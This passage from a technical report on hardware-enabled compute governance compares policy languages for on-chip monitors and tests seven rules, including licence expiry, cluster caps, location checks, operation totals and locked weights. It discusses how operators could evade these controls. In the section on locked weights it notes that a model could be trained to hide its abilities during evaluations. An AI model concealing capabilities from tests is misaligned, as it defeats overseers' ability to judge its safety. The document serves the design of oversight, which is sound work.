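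Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that 191 came from real mistakes in the programs. The other 44 programs were correct, and developers fixed the problem in the compiler (18), the computer's setup (14) or the verifier (12). Zheng and colleagues also drew on the kernel's own tests, some of which are deliberately faulty programs that the verifier should reject. Their findings are compatible with those of Jia, Qin and colleagues, who counted only safe programs. Neither study shows how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general.

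These costs would probably be lower for chip policies, because the 3-of-5 rule is far smaller than BMC and an authority could choose one compiler and test it with the verifier. Differences between verifier versions could still cause problems. Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that new kernels can break existing eBPF programs. If chips had different verifiers, some might reject a policy that others accepted, and could then stop working when their licences expired. The authority would have to test each policy on every version still in use.

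### Proposals to relax or replace the verifier

*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a prototype that avoids simulating every iteration of a loop. If a counter runs from 0 to 999, the prototype checks the loop body once for the whole range, then visits it again to confirm that nothing new can happen. It more than halved the number of simulated instructions for 89 of the 382 most complex programs in a test set of 6,705. But 38 programs that had passed without the prototype failed with it. Five reached the one-million-instruction limit, and the other 33 failed after the verifier had simulated very few instructions.

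Huang (2026) describes ePass, which keeps the verifier but adds runtime checks for properties that are hard to establish beforehand, such as execution limits.

In 2023, Jia, Sahu and colleagues proposed replacing the verifier. Developers would write programs in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors, and a trusted compiler would sign the result. Jia, Qin and colleagues built Rex on this idea. It uses a timer to stop programs that run too long and then releases their resources. Rex adds the Rust compiler to the trusted computing base, and Jia, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler is larger than the verifier. Rex's timer would suit a guarantee processor, but governments that distrust each other would have to agree on who runs the compiler and holds its signing key.

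In *Enabling eBPF on Embedded Systems Through Decoupled Verification*, Craun, Oswald and Williams (2023) propose running the verifier on another computer, so that a small device doesn't have to run it. A guarantee processor is such a device, but it would have to trust the other computer's result.

Proofs could remove that need for trust. In Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025), when the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it sends a formula to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel confirms each step, so the kernel doesn't have to trust the solver. The verifier had rejected one program that used a number between 0 and 499 as an index into a 501-byte table, because its computed range for the index went up to 511. A proof can establish the correct upper limit.

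With this method, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had rejected before. The figure may overstate the variety of problems the method solves, because Sun produced the test programs by compiling the same sources in different ways, and Starovoitov found many of the failures similar. The longest proofs took up 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked each in under three seconds. A guarantee processor would be slower and have less memory, so an authority might have to set a maximum proof size and rewrite any policy whose proof exceeded it.

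A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) extended the idea to loops. The developer supplies a statement that stays true on every iteration, and the checker confirms it without exploring the loop repeatedly. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far.

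## What a policy can refer to: measurements, memory and enforceable rules

Even a policy with a machine-checked proof can use only the facts that the guarantee processor supplies. A rule against moving chips abroad is easy to write in Cedar or Datalog, but the chip can't enforce it without trustworthy evidence of its location. Limits on cumulative totals also need memory that an operator can't reset. Some rules can't be enforced by any device that only monitors a computation.

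### Where facts come from

Most of the entries below come from Petrie and Aarne and from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

| Fact | How a chip could obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last licence | A secure clock, or a count of processor cycles | If the chip counts cycles, an operator can save up time by leaving it idle |
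| Operations performed | A meter on the chip | Users can reset the performance counters on today's chips |
| Kernels (the small programs an accelerator runs) | Reading the instructions sent to the accelerator | The accelerator might not follow them |
| Links to other chips | Checking each chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data | Network components see their direct connections, but perhaps not the whole cluster |
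| Location | Timing the chip's replies to servers in known places | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can reply from elsewhere |
| Approval or test result | Checking a signature | The signature shows who made the statement, not whether it is true |

To check a chip's location, a server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the signing key is within 1,500 kilometres. Internet traffic is slower than light, so a server can estimate the distance more precisely by assuming typical speeds. But an operator with an unusually fast connection could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Delaying the reply only makes the location less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst in such cases.

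Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent measurements, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. For example, a policy could deny further work if the operation counter shows an idle chip while the power meter shows a busy one. Any of the policy formats can express this check once trusted code has turned the two readings into facts.

### Totals need protected memory

A limit on cluster size needs only current facts, but a limit on total operations also needs state, meaning information the chip stores between decisions. Cedar keeps no state, so Mondl and colleagues plan to let their system refer to a record of earlier decisions. That record would still need protection from tampering.

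An operator could try to erase the total by cutting the power. O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters, which only go up and keep their value when the chip is off. Flash memory can store the total, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. The chip could instead save the total every hour and use a capacitor to run one last save if the power fails.

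Another option is to round the total up at each restart. Suppose a chip saves its total after every 1,000 units of work and adds 1,000 to the saved total whenever it restarts. If the power fails at 4,312 units, the last saved value is 4,000 and the chip restarts at 5,000, so the operator loses 688 units of its allowance. The operator can't gain units by cutting the power, but an unreliable power supply would waste part of a legitimate allowance.

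Licences need a counter too, or an operator could reuse a licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest numbering licences and having the chip reject any number lower than the last one it used. The chip would also have to reject the last number itself, or the latest licence would work again. Because new licences are rare, the chip could count them by blowing one fuse for each, which software can't reverse.

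Requests that arrive together can also exceed a limit on total work. Suppose the limit is 100 units, the total is 90 and two requests for 10 units each arrive at the same time. If the engine evaluates both before the total changes, it allows both and the total reaches 110. Trusted code can prevent this by handling one request at a time and adding its planned work to the total before that work starts.

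### What a monitor can enforce by stopping work

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only stop it. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A rule of this kind meets three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run without knowing what would have happened in other runs.
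- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

One enforceable chip rule is that a model's weights may leave a cluster only if the model has passed a safety evaluation since its last training step. The monitor needs to remember one bit for each model, "passed" or "not passed":

| State | Event | Monitor's response |
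|---|---|---|
| Not passed | Training step | Allow it |
| Not passed | Successful evaluation | Change the state to "passed" |
| Not passed | Attempted export | Stop the run |
| Passed | Attempted export | Allow it |
| Passed | Training step | Allow it and change the state to "not passed" |

If an operator trains a model, passes the evaluation, exports the weights, trains further and tries to export again, the monitor stops the run at the second export.

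The rule "every trained model must eventually undergo a safety evaluation" is unenforceable because the evaluation could always happen later. No one can ever observe a violation, and stopping the chip would only make the evaluation less likely.

A 30-day deadline would make violations detectable, but the monitor still couldn't prevent them because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by separating the actions a monitor controls from those it can only observe. In the paper's example, a monitor can block logins for three time units after a failure because it controls logins, but it can't ensure that a delivery follows a request within three time units.

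Authorities can often rewrite such a rule so that it restricts something the chip controls. For example, the chip could block all other work if 30 days have passed since training without a successful evaluation. Expiring licences work the same way.

Basin and colleagues also studied whether an algorithm can determine in advance that a rule is enforceable. If the rule describes the permitted sequences of events as a regular language, an algorithm can always determine this, though the problem is PSPACE-complete. For context-free languages, the question is undecidable. LangSec's preference for simple languages therefore makes sense for sequences of events as well as message formats.

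A chip that does nothing satisfies every enforceable rule. A monitor can therefore block forbidden work, but it can't guarantee that licensed work will continue. A government worried about a hidden kill switch would have to analyse the policy itself, and even a policy that always allows licensed work can't prevent a hardware failure.

A monitor can't judge secrecy from one run, because whether a chip's reports reveal something about a model depends on what the chip would have reported about other models. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the chip loads the weights, but that would block legitimate reports too.

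### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can do more if it can delay actions. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) analyses monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then release them if the series turns out to be permissible.

Suppose an operator asks to export a model's weights before the model has passed its evaluation. A monitor that can only stop work would end the run, whereas an edit automaton could hold the weights in encrypted storage and release them once the evaluation succeeds. A guarantee processor on the path of all outgoing data could do this if it had enough storage.

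*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that edit automata can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. One such rule requires any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the audit takes place. If the audit never happens, the program has no visible effect, which counts as obeying the rule. Applied to chips, this method would keep an untested model's outputs inside the cluster, but it wouldn't make anyone test the model.

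Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an action that needs a response from outside, such as an email whose reply the program is waiting for. Chips in a training run have this problem because they constantly exchange results and can't continue without the replies. Delaying the final export is much more practical than delaying the traffic between chips.

### No checker can judge every workload

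Each of these monitors has to recognise the events named in its rule. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages, which works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. For AI chips, "training step" is hard to define because developers keep changing how they train models.

An authority cannot always avoid this problem by examining each program before it runs, because Rice's theorem applies to workloads written in ordinary programming languages as well as to policies. For example, a workload could train a dangerous model only after some other program finishes, and no checker can always predict whether that program will finish.

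The theorem also requires an exact definition of "dangerous". *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which is about filters for the output of language models, makes the same point about "deception". Someone has to specify the property and the programs it applies to. "Dangerous" could mean that the model scores above a certain level on a set of tests, but then the checker would have to predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet.

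*The Two Boundaries* presents a choice between restricting what programs can express and accepting that no method can decide how all of them will behave. Petrie and Aarne propose checking a log of what a chip has done, which avoids this choice.

### Logs, compute graphs and restricted frameworks

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to get facts about a workload without predicting the behaviour of arbitrary code.

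To allow a later audit, the chip takes snapshots of its memory at random times and securely stores their hashes. The developer then gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. The hashes prevent the developer from changing the snapshots afterwards. This method needs skilled auditors and reveals trade secrets, although delaying the auditors' access to the logs would make the secrets less valuable.

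**Declaring a compute graph.** A compute graph lists each operation and the data it uses and produces. Developers can declare the whole graph in advance if the steps don't depend on the data, as when a simple neural network runs a fixed number of times. In "mixture of experts" models, the parts of the network used depend on the data, so developers can't declare the whole graph in advance but can declare each operation as it happens.

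The guarantee processor then recomputes a random sample of operations to check the declarations. If it can check 1 in every 192 operations and the operator can't predict which, a single false declaration has about a 0.5% chance of being in the sample. If 1,000 declarations are false, the chance of missing them all is about 0.5%. The test confirms that the operations match the declaration, but someone still has to work out what the operations were for.

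The records can also get very large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second, so guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. They allow about four person-years to develop basic checks, such as how many chips are linked, and at least ten to explore harder ones, such as whether a developer ran safety evaluations properly.

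A restricted framework could let developers reach the accelerator only through an approved set of commands. It might require the model's size before starting, or leave out loops whose number of iterations depends on the data. This applies the LangSec approach to the workload. Checks would be simpler and false alarms rarer, but developers would have to change how they work. An existing framework such as PyTorch might also contain security flaws because it wasn't designed for this purpose.

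In each of these designs, trusted code can reduce the log or graph to a few facts, such as "the declaration matched the sample" or "the run used 8,000 chips", so the policy engine doesn't need to read the original.

### Rules that depend on a classifier

Some facts come from a classifier, a program that sorts workloads by their typical patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier that uses routine measurements from each machine. It notes that many proposals for governing computing power implicitly depend on reliably identifying training. For example, a proposed international agreement would restrict large training runs but allow inference, which means running a finished model.

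A Cedar rule that uses such a classifier can be very short:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"continueWorkload", resource)
when { context.isTraining && !context.hasLicence };
```

The policy engine receives `isTraining` as true or false and cannot check whether the value is correct. Suppose 10,000 unlicensed workloads include 100 training runs, and the rest are permitted inference. If the classifier misses 5% of the training runs and wrongly flags 1% of the inference workloads, a rule that stops unlicensed training will let 5 training runs continue and stop 194 workloads, 99 of which are permitted inference. The results would be the same whether the rule was written as a table, in Datalog or as a bounded-loop program.

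Automatic analysis can't find these errors either. Cedar's tools could prove that the policy never allows an unlicensed workload when `isTraining` is true, which is weaker than proving that it never allows unlicensed training.

Experiments are needed to measure how often a classifier is wrong. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* explains that undecidability sets no minimum for the average error, so a checker that can't be perfect may still be accurate enough to use. Results also depend on the threshold for calling something training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a classifier that first asks whether a workload is AI, then whether it is training or inference. Its threshold ensures that none of the genuine inference or non-AI workloads count as training. This protects legitimate users, but making the threshold stricter can't reduce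 the number of training runs the classifier misses and may increase it.

An authority might prefer a different balance, so the classifier could supply a score from 0 to 100 and the policy could set the threshold. Signers could then see the threshold and change it without replacing the classifier. Every format described so far can compare a number with a limit.

Operators may also disguise their workloads. The same study tests its classifier on disguised training, including disguises that were missing from the classifier's training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers on old logs, which would deter operators who fear later discovery but not those willing to break the rules openly. A developer wrongly accused of training might not want to reveal the real workload, but could submit a small, harmless example that triggers the same mistake.

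Even an accurate classifier may become less useful. Ansari warns that identifying training works only while training and inference leave different patterns, and the two may become more alike. Developers are also improving models by using more computing power during inference, which a training-only rule would not cover.

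## Seven compute-governance rules written in four formats

Published proposals for AI chips contain many rules but no policy language, so the best way to test the four formats is to write some of those rules in them. Several of the seven rules below recur across proposals. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would restrict the links between chips, three would use offline licences, and two would restrict operation rates or numerical precision.

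In this test, trusted code may supply any fact that a guarantee processor could plausibly obtain. A fixed table works like the eight-rule gate, so a request passes if it meets every condition in at least one row. If a format can't do a calculation, trusted code has to do it, and the authority needs new firmware to change it.

### Rule 1: a current licence and recent firmware

Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip stop working if it has run too long without a new licence, or if the licence specifies a minimum firmware version higher than the installed one. The policy needs the result of the signature check, the chip number on the licence, the time, the expiry date and the two version numbers. The chip must also store the number of the last licence it used.

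The rule is easy to write in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when {
  context.signatureValid &&
  context.licenceChip == context.thisChip &&
  context.now < context.licenceExpires &&
  context.firmware >= context.minimumFirmware
};
```

A chip with firmware version 6 would stop under a licence that requires version 7, even if the licence had months left. Datalog and a bounded-loop program can make the same comparisons. A fixed table can only compare facts with its own contents, so the signed licence has to be a row with the chip number, expiry date and minimum version.

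Some licences expire after a certain amount of work instead of on a date. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block keeps an allowance that starts at 0 when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by 1 with each operation. The circuit does the subtraction, so the policy only has to state the rule "stop at 0". Unlike a running total of work done, the allowance can be kept in ordinary volatile memory, because an operator who cuts the power loses any remaining allowance.

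### Rule 2: at most N linked chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on the number of chips that can work together, which only an authority can adjust. Petrie and Aarne explain how guarantee processors could identify which chips belong to a cluster. The operator first declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor then creates an encryption key for its chip's outgoing data and sends the key only to the declared recipients, so other chips can't read the data.

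If trusted code counts the chips in a cluster, the rule is one comparison in any format, such as `chips <= 512`. The code has to count the whole cluster, because a cap on each chip's direct partners doesn't limit the cluster's size. Chips can pass data along, so a ring of 10,000 chips can work as one cluster even though each chip has only two partners.

Datalog can work out the size of the cluster from the list of links:

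```
reach(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
reach(X, Z) :- reach(X, Y), link(Y, Z).
size(X, N)  :- chip(X), N = count : { reach(X, _) }.
tooBig(X)   :- size(X, N), N > 512.
```

Links run in both directions, so a linked chip can reach itself and the count includes it. This takes a lot of computation for large clusters, since 10,000 connected chips produce 100 million "reach" facts. A bounded-loop program can start from one chip, mark its partners, then their partners, and deny the request once it has marked 513 chips. Neither Cedar nor a fixed table can count the chips on its own.

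Even a correct count may miss links. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry averaged training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Chips could also exchange data through the computers that host them, though this would slow training. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so a cap on fast links may become less useful.

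### Rule 3: a permitted region

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that could be ready in about a year. They separate three questions: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A chip can measure its distance from a server, but it would need a signed statement to identify its user.

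For each landmark server, the policy needs to know whether the signed reply was valid and how long it took. The chip must also remember when it last passed the check. A fixed table can express the rule like this:

| Region | First landmark | Longest round trip | Second landmark | Longest round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 milliseconds | B | 4 milliseconds |
| 2 | C | 2 milliseconds | D | 6 milliseconds |

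A signal can travel at most 600 kilometres and back in 4 milliseconds, so a chip that satisfies the first row is within 600 kilometres of both A and B. The other formats can make the same comparisons. An authority worried that a landmark was compromised could accept timings from any three of five landmarks, and a bounded-loop program would count those landmarks the same way it counts signers.

Some methods of locating a chip need more calculation. O'Gara and colleagues describe programs that estimate the chip's most likely position from historical delays or by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Trusted code or a bounded-loop program would have to do this calculation. Even then, Petrie and colleagues expect such measurements to identify only the country in most cases.

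Whoever runs the landmarks could also disable a chip by refusing to answer it. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests and landmarks run by several states. For chips with no outgoing connection, Dalrymple proposes satellites that constantly broadcast signed signals. The chip would need a trusted clock to prevent an operator from recording a signal in a permitted region and replaying it elsewhere.

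### Rule 4: a limit on the operations in a training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft would also ban post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 operations for models that existed before the agreement.

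Thousands of chips may work on one run, and each guarantee processor directly observes only its own chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore count every operation that could have contributed to a result, including those behind any data the chip received. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Each accelerator is switched off and on again, which deletes old data.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to 0.
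3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every source of work it knows about and the operations each has performed.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

#### Why one running total fails

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The table compares a single running total with the log:

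| Event | Single total | Log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B has {A: 2,000} |
| B performs 1,000 operations | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| B sends its result to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, a total of 3,000 |

The single total is 5,000 because B's figure already includes A's 2,000 operations, so A counts them twice. If the chips sent ten more messages back and forth without doing any work, the total would reach 610,000.

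Keeping the higher of two running totals would cause the opposite error. If A performs 2,000 operations and B separately performs 1,000, the higher total is 2,000, but a result that combines their work took 3,000. Chips therefore need a separate count for each source. A session's count never falls, so the highest count from a source is also the latest. This means messages can arrive late or twice without causing errors.

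#### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number, 12 bytes for the count, and one bit to mark the source as a chip or outside data. A million sources take up about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. A fast network card can send 100 gigabytes a second, so the log would add about 0.3 milliseconds to a message. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes at a time. For smaller messages, intermediate chips could summarise the counts of a group.

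A chip may keep computing while it sends a large result, so the count at the start of the message could be too low. The sender can declare a higher count, such as 4,500 when it has performed 4,000, and stop sending if it reaches 4,500. It also holds back incoming data until it has finished sending. The extra 500 doesn't build up across messages, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts.

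Operators could also disguise the result of one run as training data for another. Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash of outside data in the log, so that an auditor could check that the matching data came from people, perhaps by sampling it. Alternatively, the chip could accept only data whose hash had been published months earlier. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

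#### What each format can do with the log

The policy has to merge incoming logs, add up the counts and compare the total with a limit. A fixed table can do only the last of these. It would have two rows, with operations in units of a trillion:

| Kind of run | Maximum |
|---|---|
| New model | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Post-training of an older model | 100,000,000,000 |

Cedar can make the same comparison, but it would need an addition with a million terms to find the total itself.

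```
permit (principal, action == Action::"continueRun", resource)
when {
  context.logComplete &&
  context.totalUnits <=
    (if context.olderModel then 100000000000 else 1000000000000)
};
```

Trusted code sets `logComplete` to true only if all the data that reached the chip came with either a valid log or an approved hash. Without this condition, an operator could lower the total by hiding a source.

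Datalog can do all three jobs if the engine supports maximum values, totals and 64-bit numbers. This version covers new models:

```
best(S, M) :- seen(S, _), M = max C : { seen(S, C) }.
total(N)   :- N = sum M : { best(S, M) }.
allow()    :- logComplete(), total(N), N <= 1000000000000.
```

`seen(S, C)` means that a message reported count C for source S. An ordinary Datalog engine would store every count it received, so 1,000 messages with a million entries each could produce a billion facts. Lattice-based Datalog works better here because it stores only the highest count for each source.

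A bounded-loop program can merge and add in one pass:

```
total = 0
for i = 1 to 1000000:
    log[i] = max(log[i], incoming[i])
    total  = total + log[i]
allow if logComplete and total <= 1000000000000
```

This assumes that all chips list the sources in the same order, with 0 for any they have received nothing from. If the order differed and the program searched the whole log for each incoming entry, it could take up to 10^12 steps, which is a fixed limit but an impractical one. The simple loop would also exceed the eBPF verifier's instruction limit, so the program would need one of the kernel's own iterators.

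In practice, firmware would probably merge the logs, because this has to happen with every message. The policy would then only need to compare a total with a limit, which a table can do. But the firmware would then also determine which work is counted. For example, Petrie and Aarne note that their log may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. An authority that wanted to include this work would have to change the firmware.

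#### Each chip's own count

The whole scheme depends on every guarantee processor being able to count its own chip's operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) presents a way to estimate floating-point use from the chip's clock speed and one built-in counter, which records activity in the part of the chip that multiplies matrices. The method requires no changes to the software a chip runs. It is meant to help operators measure how efficiently they use their own chips, so they have no reason to falsify the results, but a treaty would give them one. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the main weakness of such counters is that software under the operator's control reads them.

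### Rule 5: weights stay locked until an evaluation passes

Dalrymple suggests encrypting a model's weights during large training runs and releasing them only after the model passes its evaluations. The evaluations could include having another AI system look for ways to attack the model.

A guarantee processor could enforce this rule by recording whether the model has passed its tests since its last training step. It could instead require a signed certificate that contains a hash of the tested weights. Any further training changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches the certificate. The policy then needs the two hashes, the result of the signature check and the list of tests passed, and the chip has to store only the encryption key.

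```
permit (principal, action == Action::"exportWeights", resource)
when {
  context.certificateValid &&
  context.testedHash == context.exportHash &&
  context.testsPassed.containsAll(["cyber", "biology"])
};
```

Datalog and a bounded-loop program can express this rule too, and Datalog can extend it to every model in the weights' ancestry. A fixed table needs trusted code to compare the hashes. A row can then list the required tests as bits, as the eight-rule gate lists permissions.

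It is much harder to tell whether a pass means the model is safe. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities during tests, or to behave safely only on those tests. Keeping the tests secret would help, but they consider it very difficult to verify, without exposing the developer's private information, that no such training took place. *Resourced Authority* describes a similar limit. Hardware can confirm that a particular model used a certain amount of computing power in a sandbox, but it cannot determine whether the result was harmful.

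### Rule 6: a cap on inference speed

Dalrymple also proposes limits on how much computing power AI systems use for inference and how fast they run. He suggests the world could have only 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, like taxi medallions.

A speed limit needs a clock, a count of the work done, and a memory of recent use. A common method gives the chip credits at a steady rate, up to a maximum. Suppose a chip earns 100 credits a second, can hold 200, and spends one for each token (a word or part of a word) that its model produces:

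```
credits = min(200, credits + 100 * (now - last))
last = now
if credits >= request:
    credits = credits - request
    allow
else:
    wait
```

After five idle seconds, the chip has 200 credits, not 500, so operators can't save up for a long burst. A request for 150 tokens then leaves 50 credits, and a request for 100 tokens immediately afterward has to wait half a second.

A bounded-loop program can run this code if it can store values between requests. The other formats can compare the request with the credits, but trusted code has to update the credits. A fixed table could hold the rate and the maximum for each type of licence.

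#### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A policy that can only allow or deny is a crude way to control speed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents four controls that slow a chip by degrees. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share. One reduces the cache's size, another delays requests to it, and the third limits how often it replies. The fourth control limits how many sections of a core's own memory can respond at once.

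They tested the controls in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 accelerator, and the effects depended on what the model was doing:

| Change | Slowdown when reading a prompt | Slowdown when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache reduced to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |

An authority could therefore slow down a model's output with little effect on how fast it processes input. Each control adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells to the chip, and a new setting takes effect in a single clock cycle. Performance then settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake).

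With such controls, a policy could return a speed level from 1 to 8. A table suits this well, with a row for each type of licence and a column for each control. A bounded-loop program can return a number, and Datalog can derive the highest level allowed. Cedar returns only allow or deny, but the guarantee processor could query it for eight actions, from `runAtLevel8` down to `runAtLevel1`, and use the first level it allows.

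Gradual limits could also soften licence expiry. Ansari describes a proposal in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. The strongest single control in the simulation still left about 20%. Ma and colleagues found that most pairs of controls slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, but a few slowed it more.

The speed rule still depends on measurement. The same setting slows different models by different amounts, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens per second. *Resourced Authority* requires budgets in units that hardware can meter, such as operations, tokens, running time or calls to outside tools. Operators could also spread the work over more chips. A permit that names one chip would prevent other chips from using it, but no chip can check that the issuer has created only 50,000 permits.

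### Rule 7: no reinforcement learning above a given scale

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This rule combines two proposals. Dalrymple wants to require evaluations for computations that use reinforcement learning or exceed certain limits, and the draft agreement caps post-training of older models at 10^23 operations, whatever the method.

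The policy needs as inputs whether a run uses reinforcement learning and how many operations the reinforcement learning has taken. The log from rule 4 could supply the second input if it counted these operations separately. With both inputs, any of the formats can express the rule in one line.

A more ambitious policy would recognise reinforcement learning itself from records of the computation. Datalog can describe the basic pattern:

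```
rl(New) :- wrote(Old, Text), scored(Text, Score),
           trained(New, Old, Text, Score).
```

This rule finds weights produced by training an older version of the model on its own text, using scores for that text. A developer could avoid it by discarding the low-scoring text and training on the rest without recording any scores, which would have a similar effect but not match the rule's last condition. A developer could also export the text, score it on other machines and bring the best examples back as outside data. A broader rule against training on any model's text would also ban many ordinary uses of synthetic data.

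A bounded-loop program could look for the same patterns, but the problem of defining them would remain. Petrie and Aarne list detecting reinforcement learning among the more advanced checks, after counting chips and operations. Petrie and colleagues doubt that knowing only whether a model underwent reinforcement learning would be very useful, unless research shows how a model's safety depends on its training methods.

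### Results

| Rule | Fixed table | Cedar | Datalog | Bounded-loop program | Hardest fact to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence and firmware | Yes, with the licence as a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | The time, or the work done since the last licence |
| 2. Linked chips | If trusted code counts them | If trusted code counts them | Yes | Yes | Links outside the declared network |
| 3. Region | Yes, with landmarks and time limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can estimate a position | Location near a border |
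| 4. Total operations | If trusted code adds them up | If trusted code adds them up | Yes, with maximum values and totals | Yes | Each chip's own count, and work hidden in outside data |
| 5. Locked weights | If trusted code compares the hashes | Yes | Yes, including ancestry | Yes | Whether the evaluation shows what the model can do |
| 6. Inference speed | If trusted code keeps the credits | If trusted code keeps the credits | If trusted code keeps the credits | Yes, if it can store values | Total use across many chips |
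| 7. Reinforcement learning | If trusted code detects it | If trusted code detects it | Yes, for a defined pattern | Yes, for a defined pattern | What counts as reinforcement learning |

### Languages or measurements?

All seven rules can be written in all four formats if trusted code supplies the right count, total or verdict. The choice of language matters most for rules 2, 4 and 7 if the policy has to work from raw records, and for rule 6 if the policy has to keep its own credits. A more powerful language would not help establish most of the facts in the last column. For example, an authority that replaced Cedar with Python could count linked chips in the policy itself, but it would be no better at finding hidden links or telling whether a model had concealed its abilities in a test.

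The languages are also much further along than the measurements. Cedar and eBPF are already widely used, and Iammongkol and colleagues built a working gate with a proof for its parser. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms such as metering, and another four years to deploy them widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting tamper-evident enclosures to AI chips would take 2 to 10.

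Designers of international agreements do not seem to expect chips to supply every fact. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip verification. A policy could receive an inspector's findings as signed statements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third flexHEG volume, describes rulesets as technically difficult in general and combining them with verification as more promising.

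The policies also don't apply to chips outside the system. The draft agreement estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that rate, about 1,600 could reach the 10^24 limit in a week. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s but might miss smaller ones. A developer with enough hidden chips could therefore break rule 4 without encountering a guarantee processor.

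Measurement therefore looks like the main bottleneck for these rules. That may not hold for other rules, because the people who proposed these mostly thought in terms of numbers and thresholds, which simple languages handle well.

### Rules that nobody has thought of yet

The best argument for general-purpose logic is that future rules may be different. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers cannot anticipate every policy that governments will want these mechanisms to support, and that hardware takes too long to develop for them to wait to find out.

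Limits on training operations show how quickly new needs can arise. Ansari reports four known ways around them:

- fine-tuning an existing model with fewer operations than the limit
- transferring abilities from a larger model
- enlarging a small model after training it below the limit
- using more computing power during inference

The log from rule 4 would cover the first three if all the work ran on chips with guarantee processors, because the log would still contain the earlier operations. The last would need a rule like rule 6.

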